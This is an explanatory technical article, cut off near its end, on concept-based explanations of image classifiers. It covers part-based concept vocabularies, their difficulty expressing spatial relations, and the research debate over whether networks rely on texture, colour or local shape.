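# Concept explanations of vision models beyond object parts

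## Concept explanations and what a list of parts can express

A concept explanation accounts for a machine-learning model's output in terms that people already use. If a network labels a photograph "police van", the explanation might list the van's tyre and the police logo, with a number for how much each mattered. Researchers developed these explanations for image models in the late 2010s, largely because they were dissatisfied with heatmaps over pixels, and several families of methods now exist. Many of the concepts in published examples are parts of objects, such as wheels, beaks and handles. Classes can also differ in other ways. A zebra differs from a horse in texture, and a face differs from a jumble of features in how its parts are arranged. Surroundings, number and missing features can also distinguish one class from another. Whether a list of concepts can convey such facts depends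 partly on the words in the list and partly on how a method gets from those words to a decision.

### Classifiers, activations and attribution maps

An image classifier computes a score for each class on a fixed list and predicts the class with the highest score. Modern classifiers are deep networks, which compute in layers, and the numbers a layer produces for a given image are its activations. A convolutional network slides small filters over the image. A vision transformer divides the image into patches, and each layer mixes information between them. In both, a layer's activations usually form a grid. Each grid position corresponds roughly to a region of the image and holds hundreds of numbers, one per unit. If a unit's value is high wherever a photograph shows a bicycle wheel, "wheel" is an obvious name for that unit.

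Attribution, the older way to explain a prediction, scores how much each input region or feature contributed to the output. Some attribution methods compute the derivative of the class score with respect to every pixel. Others cover a region and record how far the score falls. The result is usually a heatmap over the photograph. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, use two heatmaps of cat photographs, one with brighter ears, to illustrate the problem with this approach. Each map describes a single picture, so neither shows how much ears matter to the class "cat", and the user has no way to ask about ears in particular.

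In this literature, a concept is a human-understandable property, such as "wheel" or "striped", that is linked to a pattern in a model's activations. The set of concepts that an explanation may use is its concept vocabulary, and a vocabulary is part-based if it consists mainly of localized pieces of objects. Kim and colleagues describe explanation as a translation from the space of pixels and activations into a space of human concepts, and they concede that no translation will cover every concept people have. Post-hoc methods translate for a model that is already trained and was not built to be explained, while other methods build the concepts into the model.

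### Where the vocabularies come from

Labelled images are one source of words for concept explanations. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, merged several annotated image collections into one dataset, Broden, and treated every unit of a network as a possible detector for every label in it. For each unit they found the activation level that it exceeds at only 0.5% of positions, marked the regions of each image above that level, and compared these with the annotators' outlines. They named the unit after the concept with the greatest overlap (shared area divided by combined area), provided the ratio exceeded 0.04. Broden covers 468 kinds of scene, 584 objects, 234 parts, 32 materials, 47 textures and 11 colours, so parts are a minority of its words. When merging labels, they deliberately ignored words such as "left" and "top". A black pixel originally labelled "left front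 cat leg" is labelled "cat", "leg" and "black" in Broden, so a unit that responded only to left legs could at best be named "leg".

TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), a method from Kim and colleagues, lets the user define a concept by example. To test "striped", a user collects a few dozen pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures. A linear classifier learns to separate the two sets by their activations in a chosen layer, and the concept vector is the direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary. The TCAV score is the share of zebra images whose "zebra" score would rise if their activations moved slightly in that direction. Even a random set of pictures yields a direction, so the method repeats the training, typically 500 times, and keeps only concepts whose TCAV scores differ reliably from 0.5. Most of the original examples are not object parts: red for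 fire engines, stripes for zebras, Siberian huskies for dogsleds.

Users who have to supply the examples can test only concepts they have already thought of. *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues, 2019) automates the search with a method called ACE. It cuts 50 images of a class into segments at three resolutions, chosen to catch textures, parts and whole objects. It then groups segments with similar activations, discards the outliers and computes a TCAV score for each group. For basketball photographs, the most important group was the players' jerseys, ahead of the ball. The researchers inspected 50 training images and found a jersey in 48 of them.

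*This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) introduced ProtoPNet, a network whose vocabulary consists of picture fragments, not words. Training selects ten prototype patches per class from the training images. For a new image, the network compares each prototype with every position in a 7-by-7 activation grid and keeps only that prototype's best match. For an image of a clay-coloured sparrow, for instance, a prototype of that species' head scored 3.954 and a prototype of a Brewer's sparrow's head scored 1.447.

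A concept bottleneck model first predicts concept scores g(x) from an image x, then computes its decision f(g(x)) from those scores alone. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) ran their main test on photographs with CUB, a dataset of 11,788 pictures of 200 bird species with 312 yes-or-no attributes such as "has white throat". They kept 112 attributes and set each by majority vote within a species, so if most crows in the data have black wings, every crow is labeled as having them. A crow photographed from behind therefore still has labels for its belly. When f was a single linear layer, the best variant misclassified 19.9% of test birds, against 17.5% for an ordinary network. A radiologist or birder can also correct a wrong concept score and see how the prediction changes, which an ordinary network does not allow.

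Labeling attributes by hand takes a lot of work, so many later concept bottleneck models use CLIP instead. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, has an image encoder and a text encoder, trained on captioned images from the web to place each image near its caption in a shared vector space. The cosine of the angle between an image's vector and a phrase's vector measures how well the phrase fits the image, so any phrase can become a concept without hand labeling. But the score measures association, so it can be high even when the concept is absent from the image. *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) compared CLIP's scores for images with and without a given concept and found failure rates of 40 to 50%, often with higher scores for the images that lacked the concept.

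The phrases usually come from a language model. A common method is to prompt it for the most important features of a class, the things commonly seen around it, and its superclasses. In the examples in *Hyperbolic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), the answers for a beer glass include a handle and a sturdy base, but also a bar, a coaster and a napkin. *Language in a Bottle* (2022), which introduced the LaBo method, lists "black-and-white striped fur" for the badger. Some of its phrases describe things that no photograph shows, such as the advice to keep a bow somewhere safe and dry.

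Sparse autoencoders also start without words. They rewrite each activation as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary, and the entries are named afterwards. *What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann et al., 2026), a survey of more than 100 papers on concept bottlenecks, distinguishes these dictionaries from bottlenecks because they are used to find many features after training and do not force the decision through a small set.

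"Part-based" therefore describes many explanations but not the field's whole vocabulary, which has included textures, colours, materials and scenes since 2017. Even the CUB attributes mostly attach a colour, pattern or shape to a part. Terms for relations between two things are much rarer. They appear occasionally in generated phrases, such as LaBo's "sitting on a stool in front of a drum set" for drumming, but no method above collects them systematically.

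### Pooled scores and the swapped face

Many of these methods share one form. Write s_k(x, p) for the strength of concept k at position p of image x. The method first reduces each map of strengths to one number, often the maximum over positions:

c_k(x) = max over p of s_k(x, p)

It then gives each class a score that is a weighted sum:

class score = sum over k of w_k c_k(x)

Concept k contributes w_k c_k(x), and the explanation lists the largest contributions. ProtoPNet follows this form exactly, with a prototype in place of each named concept. *This looks like what?* (2025), a review of the models that grew out of ProtoPNet, gives the simple linear layer on top of the prototypes as one reason to call these models interpretable. Chen and colleagues themselves note that ProtoPNet is similar to "bag-of-visual-words" models, an older technique that described an image by the local fragments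 it contained.

Two images with the same c_k for every k therefore get the same class score and the same explanation. For example, suppose we have a photograph of a face and a copy with the nose and mouth swapped, and the class "face" has three concepts with the weights below.

| Concept | Strongest position, normal face | Strongest position, swapped face | Pooled score | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
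| Eyes | top | top | 0.9 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| Nose | middle | bottom | 0.8 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Mouth | bottom | middle | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.7 |

Both pictures score 3.7, for the same three reasons in the same proportions. Averaging over positions instead of taking the maximum would not change this, because an average doesn't depend on order either.

If the table describes a bottleneck model, the explanation is accurate and the model cannot tell the two pictures apart. If the table is a post-hoc explanation of another network, that network may well give the swapped face a low score, and the explanation then leaves out the reason.

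Real networks are less clear-cut than this example because the activations at one position depend on a wide region of the image. A nose with no mouth below it may score 0.6 instead of 0.8, which lowers the total to 3.4. The explanation does change, but it reports a weaker nose even though every pixel of the nose is the same. The network has responded to the arrangement of the parts, and the explanation attributes this to the nose because its vocabulary only has words for parts.

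### From "where" to "how"

Tomaszewska and Biecek (2024) describe this gap as a general problem in *Position*, a paper that urges researchers not to explain vision models without context. Their central figure shows two images with the same two triangles at different angles to each other. A model could learn to put the images in separate classes, but a heatmap would highlight both triangles in both images, and replacing the highlighted regions with concept names would give "two triangles" each time. Earlier researchers had called for explanations to move from *where* a model finds its evidence to *what* that evidence is. Tomaszewska and Biecek want a further move from "where" to "how", meaning how the objects in a scene relate to each other, and they compare these relations to the interaction terms of a statistical model.

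They sort spatial relations into distance, inside or outside, order, and orientation, using mostly everyday examples. A person wearing a stethoscope is probably a physician, and a person touched by its far end is probably a patient. Two pieces of bread with the meat on top do not make a proper hamburger. They also say that an ordinary convolutional network "most probably" accepts the swapped face as a face, while a capsule network, which is designed to keep track of spatial relations, would reject it. Heatmaps for the two networks would most likely mark the same eyes, nose and mouth, even though the outputs differ.

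The triangle argument needs no experiment, since it concerns only what a list can express. Their experiments are weaker support. They fine-tuned a ResNet-50 (a convolutional network) and a vision transformer on two tasks: estimating the distance to the nearest vehicle in KITTI, a set of street photographs taken from a car, and estimating the angle of a simple shape in dSprites, a synthetic dataset. They then inspected a few heatmaps from five attribution methods by eye. One method, LIME, highlighted the nearest vehicle, but nothing in the heatmap indicated that the task was about distance, and a model that sorts cars from planes could have produced the same heatmap. Both tasks also concern one object at a time, so concepts such as "vehicle at 8 to 20 metres" or "shape tilted by 40 degrees" would cover them without any relation between two things. The experiments show that heatmaps leave out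 properties that decide the label, but they do not test concept vocabularies.

An experiment with ACE gives some reason to think that arrangement matters less than the examples suggest, at least for some classes. For each of 100 classes, Ghorbani and colleagues pasted segments of the four most important concepts at random places on a blank image. They then gave these collages to Inception-V3, a convolutional network trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. The network classified more than 80% of the collages correctly for 20 of the classes, including zebra and liner, and more than 40% for over half of the classes. When the network classifies a collage correctly, an unordered list of concepts is enough for the prediction. Errors could come from the lost arrangement, but they could equally come from the lost background or the strangeness of fragments on a blank canvas. The segments also keep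 their internal arrangement, so a fragment that shows a whole head still has the eyes and beak in order.

### Three replies

Defenders of plain concept lists can rightly answer that a score for "face" may already encode the arrangement of its parts, which is how networks with a pooled last step can be sensitive to layout at all. *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On* (Akash, Bhusal and colleagues, 2026) sets out to explain ResNets whose final layer receives only an average over positions. If such a network separates the normal face from the swapped one, earlier layers must already have encoded the difference in the individual features. The weighted sum then describes the last step correctly, but the concept names are not informative enough. From the explanation "face: 0.2", the user can learn that the picture is a poor face, but not that the nose is below the mouth, which is what they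 wanted to know.

Another reply is that concept maps keep their positions until pooling, so a method can show them. In *Show and Tell*, Benou and Riklin Raviv (2025) used this idea to build a bottleneck model, SALF-CBM. They draw a small red circle on each training image at each point of a 7-by-7 grid. The circle directs CLIP towards the region it surrounds, and CLIP's cosine scores for each concept phrase across the grid form that concept's map. A linear layer then learns to produce these maps from an existing network's features. With 4,741 concepts for ImageNet, the model classified 76.26% of images correctly, compared with 76.13% for the original ResNet-50. In one case the model mistook a traffic light for a parking meter, and the prediction became correct when the researchers raised the values of two concepts, "a flashing light" and "the ability to change color", in the region of the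 lights.

SALF-CBM thus shows its user where each concept is, but it computes the class score from the maps after pooling. If the researchers had added the same amount of "a flashing light" to a patch of sky instead, an average over positions would have changed by exactly the same amount. A person can see from two maps that one concept is above the other, but the class score does not use that relation.

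A designer could drop the pooling and let the last layer weight every position separately. TCAV comes close to this. It flattens the grid of activations and keeps a separate weight for each position, so a concept vector can encode position in the frame. In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) used this to build concept vectors for "striped, on the left" and "striped, on the right". They trained a network on synthetic pictures with a class "striped triangles on the left". The network was highly sensitive to the left-hand concepts for this class, but its sensitivity to the right-hand ones often did not differ from chance.

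A weighted sum over positions can express only some relations between two parts. If every image has one nose and one mouth, the sum can compute the nose's height minus the mouth's height, which is positive exactly when the nose is higher. No such sum can detect whether they touch. Suppose there are four places in a row and the score is f(place of nose) + g(place of mouth). A nose at 1 touches a mouth at 2, and a nose at 4 touches a mouth at 3, so both images should score high. A nose at 1 doesn't touch a mouth at 3, and a nose at 4 doesn't touch a mouth at 2, so both of these should score low. But each pair of images has the same total score, f(1) + f(4) + g(2) + g(3), so the touching images can't both score higher than the other two. Detecting touch requires combining the two positions before the sum, as an interaction term would.

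The most direct remaining remedy is to add composite concepts such as "nose above mouth" to the vocabulary. The standard form allows this, and a text-based vocabulary can include the phrase as written. The problem is the number of candidates. With n parts and r ordered relations, there are r n(n−1) candidates, because each relation can link any part to any other in either order. Twelve bird parts and four relations (left of, right of, above, below) give 4 × 12 × 11 = 528 candidates, already more than the 312 attributes of CUB. The 234 parts of Broden give 218,088. Dropping redundant pairs halves the count, since "A left of B" means the same as "B right of A", but adding a relation among three things, such as "between", multiplies it again.

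These totals are upper limits, and most candidates would be useless for any given class. They still matter because each concept needs a detector, and because the set must be sufficient for the task but small enough for a person to inspect, as Knab and colleagues note in their survey. Explainers that add relations learn only a few rules from examples, in an attempt to keep the set small. The relations must also be scored, and if CLIP is unreliable at detecting even a single concept, its scores for "nose above mouth" need checking before anyone builds a bottleneck on them.

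### Expression, representation and use

The face, the triangles and the red circles raise different problems, and it helps to separate three questions: whether the vocabulary can express the fact, whether the model represents it (meaning it can be recovered from the activations), and whether the decision depends on it.

A property can be expressible without the network representing or using it. Every CUB attribute is expressible by definition, but Koh and colleagues found that ordinary bird classifiers represent the attributes rather poorly. When they trained linear classifiers to predict the concepts from such a network, 9.3% of the predictions were wrong, against about 3% for the bottleneck models. A network can also represent a property without using it. Nicolson and colleagues built a dataset in which the only red shapes were triangles and then tested the class "striped triangles", for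 which colour is irrelevant. TCAV gave a high sensitivity score for red. Yet the network classified all 2,374 striped triangles in the test set correctly, so it is unlikely to have relied on colour. Because red and triangular went together in training, their concept vectors pointed in similar directions, and the score for red included the effect of triangular.

The methods address different questions. Network Dissection addresses representation: it finds a unit that matches a label but does not test whether any decision depends on that unit. TCAV is meant to measure dependence, with the risk just described. A bottleneck model seems to answer all three questions at once, because its decision uses only the concept scores, but this holds only if each score encodes the property it is named for and nothing else. Knab and colleagues state the underlying assumption formally as the class being independent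 of the image given the concept scores. When the vocabulary lacks a property the task requires, that information is either lost at the bottleneck or leaks through in the exact values of scores named for other properties.

### A bird classifier tied to parts

*Spatially Grounded Concept Bottleneck Models via Part-Factorized Attention* (Ramachandram, 2026) makes the best current case for a vocabulary of parts, but it also shows the leak. In an ordinary bottleneck, each attribute detector may look anywhere in the image, so the detector for throat colour can succeed by reading a patch of wing that correlates with throat colour. Ramachandram's model ties attributes to parts. A frozen DINOv3, a vision transformer that Meta trained without labels, turns the photograph into a 32-by-32 grid of features. Twelve part queries, one each for beak, wing, tail and so on, collect features from the grid. The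 model predicts 293 of the 312 CUB attributes using only the query for the part in their name. It predicts the other 19, which concern overall size and shape, from a separate query that covers the whole bird.

The model classified 88.9% of test birds correctly. Ramachandram checked whether the queries attend to the right body parts by counting how often the strongest attention fell within one grid cell of a point that annotators had marked on the part. It did so 70.4% of the time. This result depends on a training term that pulls each query towards the marked points; without it, the figure was 8.0%. With marks on about 27 photographs, half a percent of the training set, it was 52.8%.

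The model still classified 86.4% of birds correctly even though its queries were in the wrong place 92% of the time. High accuracy is therefore poor evidence that a bottleneck's concepts mean what their names suggest. The standard version trains the concept detectors and the final layer together. Ramachandram also trained a second version, in which he trained the detectors only on the attribute labels and the final layer afterwards. Accuracy fell from 89.0% to 77.1%, while the average calibration error of the concept scores fell from 0.221 to 0.020. When he corrupted half of the concepts at random, the second version lost nearly all its accuracy, while the standard version's accuracy barely changed. About twelve points of the standard version's accuracy therefore seem to depend on information that the attribute names do not describe.

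Even 77.1% accuracy across 200 species is a strong result for a list of parts with colours, patterns and shapes. The task suits the list, since birders distinguish species by such marks and CUB's attributes record them. The comparisons include no classifier that uses the DINOv3 features directly, so they do not show how much the vocabulary reduces accuracy. The guarantee of separation is also limited. A wing attribute cannot use the beak query, but the transformer has already mixed information between patches, so the features at the wing may contain information about the beak. Ramachandram restricts the method to images of a single object in a fairly standard pose.

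The model excludes scene context by design, using a learned filter to suppress the background. It uses the typical layout of a bird to find its parts. Each part query has a preferred location in the frame, which starts at the average position of that part in the annotated photographs, and attention falls off with distance from it. At the initial width of five grid cells, a beak twenty cells away would get about one three-thousandth of the attention weight that the same features would get at the preferred location. But none of the 312 attributes describes where one part lies relative to another, although three compare the length of the bill with that of the head. The explanation would therefore probably show a misplaced beak as the wrong kind of beak.

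## Texture, colour and local shape

Texture is the most obvious kind of evidence that a list of parts leaves out. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) defines a texture as an image region with spatially stationary statistics. Roughly, this means that the mix of colours, contrasts and orientations is the same throughout the region. An annotator can outline and count the wheels of a car, but a texture such as fur or gravel has no boundary of its own and can't sensibly be counted, because half a patch of fur is still fur. A texture can also extend across both object and background, as when a moth rests on bark. The same is largely true of colour.

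Pooled concept scores suit texture quite well, because pooling discards spatial order and a texture doesn't depend on it. The average of a "striped" map usefully measures how much of the picture is striped. The maximum is less useful, since a zebra and a horse under a striped blanket could both score 0.9. A concept bottleneck model can therefore use texture if its concept list includes texture words. How much it matters when those words are missing depends on how much networks rely on texture, which researchers have disagreed about since 2018.

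### The cue-conflict experiment

Convolutional networks could still classify images whose overall layout researchers had scrambled, and networks that only see small patches did surprisingly well on ImageNet. These results were already evidence against the usual account in the 2010s, which was that early layers detect edges, middle layers combine them into parts such as wheels and windows, and late layers combine the parts into objects. A part-based vocabulary would match the computation well if that account were right.

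Geirhos and colleagues first tested four ImageNet networks on pictures with one kind of evidence removed. The networks recognised far fewer black silhouettes and edge drawings than people did, but this may have been because networks trained on photographs tend to fail on images that don't look like photographs. The researchers therefore made hybrid images that looked fairly natural but whose shape and texture conflicted, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant.

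They made the hybrids by style transfer, which adjusts the pixels of a new image until its activations in a trained network resemble those of a "content" image, here the cat, and the correlations between its features resemble those of a "style" image, here the elephant skin. The method computes the correlations over all positions at once, so they describe what the skin looks like but not where anything is. The content images showed 160 objects from 16 categories on white backgrounds. The 48 style images were close-ups, except that for bottles, which have almost no texture, the researchers used pictures of many bottles side by side. They used only source images that all four networks classified correctly, replacing any that failed. They made 1,280 hybrids and excluded from the analysis the 80 that combined a category with itself.

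Ten people saw each hybrid for a fraction of a second, followed by a noise pattern, and then clicked on one of 16 icons. The measure was:

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

Answers that matched neither category did not count. People scored 95.9%, AlexNet 42.9%, GoogLeNet 31.2%, ResNet-50 22.1% and VGG-16 17.2%. For the cat with elephant skin, ResNet-50 gave "Indian elephant" a probability of 64%, and none of its top three answers was a kind of cat.

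Geirhos and colleagues then repainted every picture in ImageNet in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that surface texture no longer predicted the class. A ResNet-50 trained on this Stylized-ImageNet had a shape bias of 81%. The architecture was the same, so the ordinary network's low shape bias must come largely from its training data. The new network classified only 60.2% of ordinary ImageNet photographs correctly, compared with 76.1% for the standard one. Training on both sets and then fine-tuning on ordinary photographs raised accuracy to 76.7% and improved object detection. The stylized networks were also more robust to most kinds of noise and distortion, which is a large part of why people tried to increase shape bias.

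### Objections to the hybrids

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, reject the conclusion. They first object that the style transfer used to build the hybrids carries over colour and pieces of contour as well as texture. An image with the shape of a boat and the "texture" of chairs therefore contains recognisable bits of chair, which follows almost directly from using crowds of objects as textures.

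They also object that the texture fills the whole frame while the shape occupies only the object. A convolutional network adds up evidence over positions, so the texture class has an advantage unrelated to any preference for texture. A control experiment by Geirhos and colleagues gives this objection some support. The networks' texture bias was weaker when the textures were cut out along the object's silhouette and the background was left white. The researchers warn that these images are harder to interpret because shape and texture are less cleanly separated.

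Their remaining complaint about the design is that people answered by clicking on small silhouette icons, which may have nudged them towards shape. In another control, people whom the experimenters told to ignore shape and answer by texture still gave mostly shape answers, which is evidence against a large effect. The icons could still have influenced them, but icons alone are unlikely to explain a score of 96%.

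Burgert and colleagues also object more generally to cue-conflict tests. When two cues conflict, the network may follow one because it is conspicuous, even if the network does not need that cue on ordinary photographs. To measure what the decision depends on, they remove one cue at a time and record how much accuracy remains.

### Removing one cue at a time

To remove shape, Burgert and colleagues cut the image into a grid of square patches and shuffle them. A 3-by-3 grid on a 224-pixel image gives patches about 75 pixels wide. Shuffling these destroys the object's outline but leaves fairly large pieces intact, and they call this global-shape suppression. A 6-by-6 grid gives patches about 37 pixels wide and also cuts up those pieces, which they call local-shape suppression. To remove texture, they use a bilateral filter, which replaces each pixel with an average of its neighbours, weighted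 towards those of similar colour. This smooths fur or gravel but mostly preserves strong edges. To remove colour, they convert the image to greyscale.

The test set had 50 photographs for each of 16 categories, most of which a ResNet-50 had classified with high confidence. Twenty people took part, and no one saw two versions of the same photograph. They chose from written category names instead of icons and had a "not clear" button. The table shows accuracy on the altered images divided by accuracy on the originals.

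| | Global shape removed | Local shape removed | Texture removed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 0.97 | 0.76 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| ResNet50, basic training | 0.83 | 0.28 | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| ResNet50, modern training | 0.94 | 0.62 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| EfficientNet | 0.87 | 0.24 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| ViT | 0.93 | 0.64 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| CLIP ViT | 0.96 | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.98 |

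The models and the people all lose the most accuracy when the small patches move. The ResNet50 with basic training loses nearly three quarters of its accuracy. The same architecture loses well under half with longer training and stronger augmentation, so this weakness also depends heavily on training, though EfficientNet has it despite modern training methods. CLIP's image encoder comes closest to the human figures. Burgert and colleagues conclude from these results that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape, meaning edges and contours within a small region, and that Geirhos and colleagues may have mistaken this for reliance on texture.

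In a separate test on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, the pattern held for 88%, which were harder to recognise without local shape than without texture. As one might expect, the exceptions included corn, guacamole, stone wall, spider's web and zebra, which depended unusually little on local shape. The zebra is also the standard example of a texture concept in the TCAV literature, and it illustrates such a concept well but is not typical of ImageNet classes.

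Other kinds of images gave different rankings. Burgert and colleagues trained the same ResNet50 architecture from scratch on five medical datasets and five sets of aerial and satellite images. Among the medical sets, greyscale conversion reduced performance most consistently, except on chest X-rays, which are already greyscale. Texture mattered for tissue slides and blood cells but hardly at all for skin lesions or retinas. On the aerial and satellite images, the filter caused large drops in all five datasets, and greyscale conversion also reduced performance. Many of the classes in these datasets, such as farmland or dense housing, have a characteristic surface when seen from above but no parts in the usual sense, so part-based concepts would explain little about them.

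### Are the drops comparable?

The headline comparison, 0.28 against 0.80, is unfair because shuffling removes more shape than filtering removes texture. Burgert and colleagues measured both operations on 800 ImageNet images, using scores that equal 1 for an unaltered image. The filter left 0.52 of the texture and 0.80 of the shape. Shuffling on the 6-by-6 grid left all of the texture and 0.18 of the shape.

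The basic ResNet50 lost about 20% of its accuracy when half the texture was removed, and about 72% when more than four fifths of the shape was removed. Dividing each loss by the amount removed gives 0.43 for texture and 0.88 for shape. The effect of shape is still larger, but by a factor of two instead of three and a half. This correction assumes that accuracy falls linearly, and there is no particular reason why it should. A network might still classify images well with half the texture left but fail completely with a tenth of it.

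The scores are also questionable. The shape score compares edges pixel by pixel with the original, so a patch that has moved counts as lost even if every contour inside it is intact. The texture score depends on variation within 11-pixel windows and on fine detail generally, so shuffling can break up a broad pattern, such as a giraffe's blotches, without lowering the score. Removing "local shape" may therefore also remove some coarse texture.

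Shuffling also adds straight seams between patches. As a control, Burgert and colleagues drew the seams on images without moving any patches. On an 8-by-8 grid, the seams alone reduced the basic ResNet50's score to 0.54, and full shuffling reduced it to 0.07. For the ResNet50 with modern training, the scores were 0.55 and 0.34, so the seams could account for about two thirds of its loss. The seams barely affected ConvNeXtV2, which scored 0.91 with seams alone and 0.35 with shuffling. The seams interrupt some contours, so not all of their effect is an artefact, but they clearly inflate the measured local-shape effect in older networks.

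Different ways of removing texture and shape can reverse the ranking. Heinert, Gottwald and colleagues (2025), in *Shape Bias and Robustness Evaluation via Cue Decomposition*, remove texture with 16,384 steps of edge-enhancing diffusion, which spreads colour along edges but hardly across them. To remove shape, they divide the image into 32 irregular cells and fill each one with a random crop of the same image. A ResNet101 classified 33% of the images correctly without texture and 85% without shape, compared with 99% of the originals. The cells are on average about the same size as the patches in a 6-by-6 grid, so the size of the pieces can't explain the difference from Burgert's result. The networks, photographs and scoring also differ, so neither experiment refutes the other, but the finding that convolutional networks rely on local shape more than texture did not hold when the method changed.

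The comparison between the two grids is more reliable because it uses a single operation and doesn't require a common scale for texture and shape. The basic ResNet50 keeps 0.83 of its accuracy with 75-pixel patches and 0.28 with 37-pixel patches. The extra seams account for some of the difference. The rest suggests that the network uses structure that often fits inside a 75-pixel patch but not a 37-pixel one.

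### Later measurements of shape bias

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, asked 22 people to name both categories in each of the original hybrids. The participants got the shape right 78% of the time and the texture only 42% of the time. If people often can't identify the texture, they answer by shape partly because they have no alternative. This explains the human score better than the icons do, and it also fits the results from people who failed to answer by texture when told to.

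Their other criticism is that shape bias is a ratio, so a network that correctly identifies 8% of the shapes and 2% of the textures has the same shape bias as one that identifies 80% and 20%. Kim and colleagues therefore show each cue in a separate image, with white contours on black for shape and rearranged patches from the object's interior for texture. They use ten classes that people recognise by shape, such as hourglass, and ten that people recognise by texture, such as strawberry. The score for each cue is the average of 1/rank, where rank is the position of the correct label in the network's full list of answers. An ordinary ResNet-50 scores 0.56 for shape and 0.57 for texture, so it has almost no preference on this measure.

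Adversarial training, which trains a network on images with tiny perturbations chosen to fool it, shows how misleading the ratio can be. With the strongest setting of one variant, a ResNet-50's shape bias on the old hybrids rises from 22% to 74%, but its score on the clean contour images falls from 0.56 to 0.43.

The new benchmark also has weaknesses. It compares how well a network recognises the contours of an hourglass with how well it recognises the surface of a strawberry, so the result depends on the choice of classes. When Kim and colleagues used less distinctive classes, training methods meant to promote shape no longer had a significant effect. They validate the benchmark by checking that such methods raise the shape preference, and they fault Burgert's measure for failing this check. But part of the dispute is whether those methods really make networks use shape.

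One experiment suggests that fine surface detail is worth keeping for some tasks. In *Quantifying and Inducing Shape Bias in CNNs via Max-Pool Dilation*, Sawada, Iwata and Okuda (2026) compared a standard network with one whose filters cover a wider area, which earlier work had linked to stronger shape bias. They retrained only the last layer of each. The wide-filter network was better on sketches (57.6% against 54.5%) but much worse on dog breeds (45.0% against 71.5%). The researchers attribute the worse result on dog breeds to texture. However, the two networks did equally well on a dataset of textures only, so the wide filters may instead have lost small contours around the eyes and muzzle. The researchers also call texture bias inherent to convolutional architecture, which is hard to reconcile with the 81% shape bias that stylized training achieved.

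### Asking a model to look at texture

A vision-language model joins an image encoder to a language model and answers questions about pictures. In principle, a user could tell such a model which cue to use. In *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024) showed the old hybrids to a range of these models and asked which of 16 labels fitted best. The models' shape bias lay between 53% and 74%, mostly above CLIP's roughly 60%, though many of them use CLIP's encoder. Prompts asking for shape or texture, some written by another language model in a feedback loop, moved the score as low as 49% and as high as 72% with little loss of accuracy. Even the best shape prompt left the score far below the human 96%. The problems with the hybrids affect all of these figures.

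Gavrikov, Uselis and colleagues (2026), in *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting*, repeated the idea with current open models and seven other conflicts, none of which sets shape against texture. The closest combines the coarse, blurred content of one photograph with the fine detail of another. People chose the coarse image 79.5% of the time, while the models were divided. Targeted prompts helped only a little, and no prompt got the desired answer more than 68% of the time. Prompts were no better at making a model attend to one colour channel when each channel showed a different object. But when the researchers laid a printed word over a photograph, the rate at which one model followed the word rose from 7% to 99% once the prompt asked for it.

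To find out why, the researchers trained linear classifiers to recover each cue from the tokens that the image encoder passes to the language model. The classifiers could only weakly recover several of the cues that resisted prompting. A prompt can describe these cues well, but the language model receives little information about them. The encoder can apparently supply more, because when the researchers added a few learned tokens to its input, the coarse-or-fine choice followed the requested cue far more often than with any prompt.

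### Finding words for fragments and surfaces

If Burgert and colleagues are even partly right, the useful unit for many classes may be a piece of contour smaller than any named part. For an object that fills the frame, the grid results suggest a rough size for this unit of more than a sixth of the picture's width but often no more than a third. A bird's head or a car's wheel could fit into that range, so the numbers alone don't rule out parts. But a 3-by-3 grid cuts at arbitrary places and will slice through many heads and wheels. The network still does well, presumably because it needs only shapes that English has few words for, such as half a wheel arch or the curve of a neck.

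Vocabularies made of pictures avoid the naming problem but are ambiguous. A ProtoPNet prototype can show the curve of a neck without naming it, but it also shows the colour and the feathers, and the explanation does not indicate which of these produced the match. The image segments that ACE collects have the same problem, and so does a "striped" concept vector, since a stripe is both a repeating pattern and a set of contours. It could help to suppress cues by filtering the patch, converting it to greyscale or shuffling it, and to see which change lowers the score, though the three operations do not remove equal amounts of information.

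Concept lists contain few of the words that exist for surfaces. In Broden, the dataset behind Network Dissection, objects and parts outnumber textures and materials by about ten to one. Its eleven colours are probably too few for skin lesions, where the relevant difference may lie between two shades of brown. CUB ties its patterns to parts, which suits birds but would be useless for a wheat field. CLIP-based vocabularies can include surface words, but the people who wrote CLIP's training captions probably named things far more often than surfaces. If so, CLIP's scores for "mottled" or "coarse-grained" need more checking than its scores for "wheel". A simple check is to smooth each image with a bilateral filter and score it again. If the "mottled" score stays the same, it probably depends on something else, such as the kind of object that tends to be mottled.

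## Non-part concepts found by unsupervised dictionaries

The vocabulary a sparse autoencoder learns from a model's activations includes concepts that hardly anyone would have thought to list. In *Into the Rabbit Hull*, Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025) learned 32,000 entries from DINOv2, the predecessor of the DINOv3 model behind Ramachandram's bird classifier. Like DINOv3, DINOv2 was trained without labels and has no classes of its own, so a "decision" here means the output of a linear layer trained on top of it for a particular task.

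### Factorizing the activations

DINOv2 divides an image into 256 patches and computes a vector of 768 numbers, called a token, for each. Five more tokens belong to no patch: a class token, which summarizes the picture, and four registers, which give the model extra room for global information. If A is the matrix with one row per token, a sparse autoencoder approximates it as

A ≈ ZD

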